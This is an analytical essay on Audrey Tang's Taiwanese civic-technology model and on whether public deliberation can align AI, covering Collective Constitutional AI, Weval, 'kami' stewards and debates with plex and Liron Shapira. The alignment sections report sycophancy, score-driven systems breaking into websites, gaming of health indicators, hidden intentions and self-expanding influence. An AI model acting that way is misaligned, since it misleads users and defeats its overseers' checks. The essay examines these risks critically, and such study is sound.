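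### From 9% to 70%

Advocates often support the case for Taiwan with figures for rising public trust, but Tang's accounts of these figures differ. In one, trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020 because "we kept listening". In another, the same numbers are the approval ratings of two presidents, Ma and his successor Tsai Ing-wen. In a third, a "trust level" was still 20% in 2018 and almost 70% when Tsai left office in 2024.

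Approval of a president is different from trust in government, since a voter can dislike the president and still trust the tax office or the courts. Tang has also reasoned from Ma's 9% approval rating that 20 million of Taiwan's 23.5 million people did not really trust what the president said, which counts children and people with no opinion as distrustful. In 2020 The Conversation's writer could not find the source of Tang's figures on trust, asked for it on Twitter, and had a link to a Taiwanese poll within five minutes. The same article described overall trust in the government as low, even though 91% of people were satisfied with the epidemic command centre.

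The timing is a bigger problem than the wording. Ma and Tsai belonged to rival parties, so much of the rise may reflect the change of president. vTaiwan was busiest from 2015 to early 2018, and Join and the Participation Officers were also running by then. If consultation restored trust, some of the gain should have appeared in those years. Yet Tang recalls that Tsai's approval fell to around 30% or slightly lower early in her first term, as she pushed through disputed labour and pension reforms.

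The 70% figure dates from the pandemic, when Taiwan was doing better than most countries. Civic hackers helped, most famously with a map of where to find masks, though Robbins thinks admirers exaggerate the map's importance. Tang says that at the time the command centre set the agenda and g0v worked on carrying it out fairly. The figure therefore comes from a period when the government was popular but was doing less of the open-ended consultation that advocates want others to copy. It is poor evidence that a public deliberation about AI would make people trust AI companies or their regulators.

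### The 2025 recall

In the summer of 2025, voters rejected every attempt to recall opposition legislators. The recall campaign grew out of the Bluebird movement, which began in 2024 with protests over the powers of parliament. vTaiwan had used Polis early in that movement. But Tang told Haddock that "certain radical elements hijacked the conversation" from late June to late July and caused the defeat.

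Tang thought society was already healing by August, and cited a hashtag that combined phrases dear to both camps. Parliament has been slower to recover. In September 2026, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's political institutions 'failing' under divided government* reported an American scholar's view that the current deadlock comes from institutional weaknesses, which years of unified government had largely hidden. Tsai's party held both the presidency and a majority in parliament from 2016 until early 2024, which covers nearly all of Tang's time in the cabinet. During those years, the results of a consultation seldom had to get through a parliament controlled by the president's opponents. A divided parliament did pass the fraud law of July 2024, but fraud is an easier issue to agree on because no party wants to be seen defending scammers.

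The recall counts against the idea that a decade of these methods, together with a common enemy, had protected Taiwan from polarisation. It doesn't show that Polis failed, because a recall is a yes-or-no vote in which each side tries to beat the other. Before the recall, international comparisons put Taiwan among the five countries whose voters were least hostile to rival parties, though *Plurality* notes that some studies had already found a slight rise in political polarisation since the Sunflower Movement.

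### Japan, California and the problem of copying

The bluntest assessment of Taiwan's influence abroad comes from supporters of its model. Berman and two colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Taiwan's achievements had so far seen "little replicability", especially in Western countries. They published this with RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl launched and whose board had included both him and Tang. One of the colleagues, Shu Yang Lin, had co-founded Tang's office in the cabinet. They attribute the lack of replication to foreigners copying the software and overlooking the civil servants who turn its results into policy.

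The software has certainly been used outside Taiwan. Bowling Green, Kentucky, has used Polis together with a Google tool that summarises what people write. California has gone further with Engaged California, a state government programme that Tang says people in Taiwan would instantly recognise as a version of Join. The programme began with wildfire recovery, which fits Tang's condition of urgency, and later asked public employees for ideas on government efficiency. Giving employees their own space to discuss problems is close to the part of Taiwan's model that Berman and colleagues say others miss.

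According to Tang, California "pre-committed" to accepting the results. If so, it has promised more than Join, which only obliges agencies to reply. But Tang cites no law requiring the state to keep its promise, and such a promise is easiest to keep when the recommendations are cheap or already popular. California's example does weaken the argument about China, because the state has no comparable enemy and has more people than Taiwan.

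In Japan, Takahiro Anno, a science-fiction writer and AI engineer, decided to run for office after reading *Plurality*. In 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of parliament, and his new party, Team Mirai, took more than 2% of the national vote on a promise of "broad listening", Tang's term for gathering the views of many people. This shows that the approach can win votes without a minister to sponsor it. But only its own manifesto commits the party to listening to the public, and Anno's election did not require Japanese ministries to consult anyone.

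Japan also had civic technology of its own. Liu and Chiang describe Code for Japan, which works with 67 local communities and promotes Decidim, a different platform that local governments and other organisations use to collect opinions. Some of what looks like Taiwan's influence there might have happened anyway. For *Technological Innovation in the Public Sector*, Poppeck (2026) interviewed nine experts to find out what Germany could borrow from Taiwan's government technology. Jörn von Lucke writes in the preface that some Taiwanese approaches at first seemed unfamiliar to Europeans, particularly in how they balance privacy, security and individual freedom.

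The model's spread still depends on Tang more than it would if the method were fully portable. Anno started from Tang's book, and Tang speaks of the California project as "we". Weyl's plan for promoting the book also relied on Tang's personal appeal. He told TIME that the world would change if each of the most powerful heads of government spent half an hour with Tang.

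## Whether public deliberation can align AI systems

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI worked with CIP and Tang to ask members of the public how AI models should behave, and Anthropic trained a model on the answers. Anthropic's project, Collective Constitutional AI, tested the template more directly than anything in Taiwan because it produced an AI system rather than a law.

### A constitution written with Polis

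Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a language model checks their answers against the list, work that OpenAI had given to paid human raters. The first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot.

Tang described the trial in *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*, a transcript of a 2023 meeting from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. About 1,000 Americans, selected to match the population, wrote statements in Polis and voted on each other's. The best bridging statements became a new constitution, and Anthropic trained a second model on it. Tang said this model was as capable as the ordinary one and less biased.

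The recruitment avoided vTaiwan's main weakness, because nobody had to know a civic hacker to hear about it. The result suggests that a constitution written by the public can change a model's answers without making it less capable. But it doesn't separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the particular principles. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by adding more about fairness to their own list of principles.

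The sample was also an odd choice for the problem Tang wanted to solve. Tang had complained that most users of the existing models were not American, and that Muslims in particular faced implicit bias. A sample of Americans, however well balanced, leaves out most of those people.

OpenAI's project also surveyed about a thousand Americans, using software that showed them two statements at a time, from which they picked the one that mattered more. In both projects the organisers chose the subject and participants could add statements. In another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said the main lesson of the OpenAI survey was that nobody wanted the company "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone". The report on the survey was unfinished at the time.

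Neither project gave participants any power over the company. Tang hoped to work with Meta next because outsiders can download and adjust its Llama models. As Tang put it, "we don't have to wait for Meta to retune".

### Tests written by the people affected

CIP has since looked beyond the United States. Through its Global Dialogues, it asks people in many countries what they want from AI, and its Weval website collects tests based on mistakes that civil society groups in Sri Lanka and elsewhere have seen AI models make. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, published on the public archive SayIt, Tang gave the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed a patient with malnutrition, and blamed training data that contained little about the patient's culture except stereotypes.

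Weval lets the people affected choose the questions, which the surveys of Americans did not. The groups that write the tests aren't a random sample, but that hardly matters for finding faults, since a diagnosis can be wrong even if few people report it. The greater weakness is that a company can ignore a bad score. Tang said that models sometimes do worse on Weval as they improve on standard tests, so companies had probably not been training their models to do well on Weval.

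Communities can bypass the companies by running their own models. ROOST, a safety-tools organisation with Tang on its board, worked with OpenAI to release a small model that checks content against whatever standards a community has written. The community can change those standards without asking OpenAI, but it gains no say over how OpenAI's larger models behave.

### Choosing values and getting a system to follow them

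All these projects produce a description of how people want a model to behave. Developers must then make the model behave that way, including in situations that nobody described. Even if a thousand people agreed on every line of a constitution, a model trained on it might still violate it in an unfamiliar situation.

Tang accepts part of this. In the debate with Shapira, Tang said that writing humane values into a constitution was not "bulletproof", because a system could follow the wording yet preserve almost nothing of what the authors cared about.

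Training a model on individual users' approval has a different fault, which is that the model can learn to flatter them. Tang recalled that after OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' choices between pairs of answers, it was so sycophantic for a few days that it would endorse a conspiracy theory about Tang and vaccines. Tang proposes training on the approval of groups instead. If four relatives planning a holiday each consult a flattering assistant, they may end up taking four separate trips. An assistant rewarded for helping the family agree would look for a plan they all liked.

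That should reduce flattery, because people who disagree with one another are harder to flatter. But the reward still depends on what the family can see, so an assistant that hid a problem from all four members would score as well as one that solved it.

Tang also disagrees with AI companies about how to make a system behave. In a July 2026 talk published by SayIt (2026), Tang accused them of trying to control AI through evaluations, or "evals", which is "slave" spelled backwards. Tang thought a system forced to obey could become obsessed with its score and break into websites to find the answers. Two months later, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told a Japanese television programme that society's ability to check AI was falling behind what AI could do. Weval is itself a set of evaluations, so Tang may object only to companies testing for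 obedience, in which case the two views are compatible.

### plex's objection

An alignment researcher who uses the name plex raised a broader objection in a 2025 conversation with Tang. plex doubted that the world of many kami Tang had proposed could last. Each kami would be a small AI steward that serves one community with a limited purpose and limited resources. A river's kami, for example, would have no authority over the forest.

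The argument starts from the claim that a company that lets its AI system pursue profit freely will tend to earn more than a competitor whose system has to wait for human approval, and will then attract more investment and gain more influence. A rule that systems must look after people might not help much, because the companies that complied most cheaply would win. plex imagined a law requiring every spaceship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, and expected the most competitive ships to keep them in the cheapest conditions that satisfied the law. Nobody has to plan any of this, because people hand over decisions one at a time for convenience, and within a few years they may have little control left.

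Limits also become harder to maintain as systems grow more capable. plex expects that a fairly powerful system with some ability to change itself will make itself more capable and influential, since both are useful for almost any goal. If one version of a model builds the next, a safeguard can also be lost without anyone noticing.

AI systems have already begun to train other AI systems. In the Japanese interview, Tang described how OpenAI's large model Sol did the later training of a smaller one, Luna, from fairly brief instructions. Sol chose the settings, allocated the processors and checked the run. Tang did not think this was necessarily dangerous, because the smaller model is usually less capable, but said people worry about a model training one larger than itself.

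An agreement to keep AI systems limited would be hard to enforce. A company can loosen its restrictions a little at a time, and plex argued that hiding such changes is much easier than detecting them. By the time outsiders were sure that a company had broken the agreement, its system might already have a decisive lead.

Tang suggested publishing measures of social health, such as how fast people are becoming polarised, so that everyone could see if AI systems were making things worse. plex answered with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to score well on it. A sufficiently capable system could keep every indicator looking healthy while people lost control in ways nobody had thought to measure. Good indicators might keep society safe up to a higher level of AI capability, but plex doubted that this would give society much more time if capability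 was growing exponentially.

vTaiwan had a small taste of this problem when Airbnb emailed its members in Taiwan and asked them to support it on Polis. Tang told the 2023 meeting that such campaigns don't pay, because extra people who vote alike enlarge their group without giving its views more weight. That protects against a company trying to push its own statement to the top. It doesn't protect against one that only wants to block a rule, which even a small group can do.

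### Tang's replies

Each kami is designed with limits on its purpose, its budget and how fast it can act, which are supposed to stop it from taking on more as it becomes more capable. One kami might simulate proteins for cancer research and another might help laboratories share knowledge, but Tang would not give any single system the goal of curing cancer.

Limiting an AI system to a specific purpose would make it easier to check, as Tang argued on Japanese television, because people who know what a system is for also know what to test. But plex was more worried that limited systems would lose to unlimited ones, and limiting a kami does not slow its competitors.

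Tang therefore also relies on technology that makes defence easier than attack, an approach associated with the programmer Vitalik Buterin. If communities could protect themselves easily, an aggressive system would gain less from having no limits. Tang's example is the AI system that scans for scam advertisements in Taiwan. People report new kinds of scam, while the system finds the familiar ones, checks with the celebrity shown whether the video is genuine, and has the fakes taken down.

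It is a good example of a limited system doing useful work, though its opponents are fraudsters, not more capable AI systems. Tang also told Shapira to expect a period when attack would be easier than defence, first in hacking and persuasion and perhaps later in biology. Communities would need their kami most during that period.

In response to the problem of competition, Tang pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. plex thought it had worked because there were good, cheap replacements for Freon, the best-known of these chemicals. Tang replied that the replacements were not commercially ready when countries made the commitment, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them. A similar deadline might make companies build AI that people can inspect and steer.

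Tang's reply addresses the point about replacements, but plex also argued that no country has ever held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. A manufacturer that gave up Freon could still sell refrigerators, but if plex is right, a company that gave up unlimited AI might be giving up the most profitable product.

plex and Tang also agreed on some points. plex thought that public deliberation could help humanity decide what future it wants, and could help alignment researchers who don't share definitions of the problem. plex ranked Tang's work among the most useful approaches available, but still expected that powerful systems would need a general theory of alignment first. Tang accepted that a well-coordinated society should stop building more capable AI if nobody could find a safe way to do it.

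### Shapira's objections

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In a debate with Tang at the end of 2025, Shapira focused on how little time there might be. He described a model that improves itself so quickly that dozens of generations pass in a week, which Tang agreed was plausible. Shapira then argued that Tang's methods depend on trial and error, and that people may not get a second try after losing control of such a system.

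Tang expects smaller failures to come first and teach people what to do, as the SARS epidemic prepared Taiwan for Covid-19. The comparison holds only if the early failures resemble the later one. SARS and Covid-19 are both respiratory diseases, so masks and contact tracing work against both. A mistake by today's AI systems might teach people little about a system that can hide its intentions, and a week would be too short to apply the lesson anyway.

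Shapira also thought that some companies would always sell AI that maximises whatever the customer asks for, much as social media companies had maximised attention. Tang's answer was to make it easy for customers to leave. Phone companies had to compete harder once people could keep their numbers when they switched, and Tang said that a Utah law would do the same for social networks from July 2026 by letting users take their contacts and conversations with them. This would help people who want to leave a harmful product, but it would do little about the kind of competition plex described, in which customers prefer the AI system with fewer limits because it makes them more money.

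Finally, Shapira asked whether governments should prepare an off switch for advanced AI. Tang called this defensible but politically unlikely, like asking people in the early days of ozone research to give up refrigeration. Tang would rather invest in measuring the danger and in AI designs whose workings people can inspect. Tang said, citing an online bet, that such designs had roughly even odds of matching the best models within two years. Shapira objected that people had decades to act on the ozone layer, while many experts think there are only a few years to act on AI. Tang replied that a shorter timeline does not change the policy trade-off, but it surely does if the alternatives may arrive too late. Tang conceded that "we're certainly doomed" if humanity never switches to safer designs.

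### What civic.ai concedes

Tang and Caroline Green, research partners at Oxford, are more cautious in *6-Pack of Care*, on the civic.ai website. They write that "Civic AI", their name for systems that answer to the people they affect, complements the alignment work of the leading AI companies but does not replace it, and that it "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". They want it to govern places where AI systems are already in use, such as care homes, classrooms and councils.

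This gives up the boldest version of the claim for Taiwan's template, that its methods can make AI itself safe. It is also hard to reconcile with Tang's remark that relationships between people and AI systems can "easily" rectify dangers such as AI escaping human control. It does not affect the other two versions, which are about choosing values and writing rules.

Kami depend on other people's alignment work more than the word "complements" suggests. A care home that ran its kami on a large company's model would rely on that company to have trained it well. Residents could switch off a misbehaving kami only if they noticed the problem. Tang and Green add that keeping a system local does not prove that the community controls it.

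### Who would act on the answers

Rules about AI need someone to enforce them. The 2024 assembly on scam advertising advised a ministry that could draft a law, and the law applied to platforms that wanted to keep selling advertisements in Taiwan. The most capable AI models come from a few companies in the United States and China, and no decision by Taiwanese citizens can stop those companies from training another one. Taiwan is also excluded from the United Nations. Asked about this in an interview, Tang said "we toil tirelessly from the sidelines", according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

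The American government has the power that Taiwan lacks but has not agreed on how to use it. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, notes that the heads of the leading AI companies are asking for regulation while Congress and the president remain far from consensus. The White House and some of the companies have signed a commitment, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes as a step towards self-regulation. The commitment is voluntary, so a company could agree to everything a citizens' assembly recommended and later withdraw.

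Some advocates want public deliberation about AI to be global. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, when the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked how far the public could settle questions of AI policy, Tang recommended deliberation at several levels, including assemblies of randomly selected people. In an article for Fortune, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) imagined a global assembly working alongside local ones. Their precedent was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with a multilingual website that had five million visitors.

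This answers the complaint about all-American samples well, and it shows that deliberation across many languages is feasible. But the European conference had the backing of the European Commission, which can propose laws, and no world body has comparable authority over AI companies.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, has since become more wary of AI companies. In 2023 she was advising OpenAI's programme on democratic input, as she and her colleagues disclosed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, which she argues could slow the development of dangerous AI.

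An independent assembly's conclusions would be harder to dismiss as the work of a company or a rival state. An assembly could also tell governments more than opinion polls do. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what people think about particular proposals. But an assembly could slow AI development only if governments enforced its decisions, and the American and Chinese governments would each have to believe that the other was doing so. In the debate with Shapira, Tang suggested starting with smaller, local red lines as practice for an international treaty. Taiwan's rule on unverified advertisements could count as one, although it was easier to enforce than a limit on AI training would be, because a reporter could test it by trying to place an advertisement.
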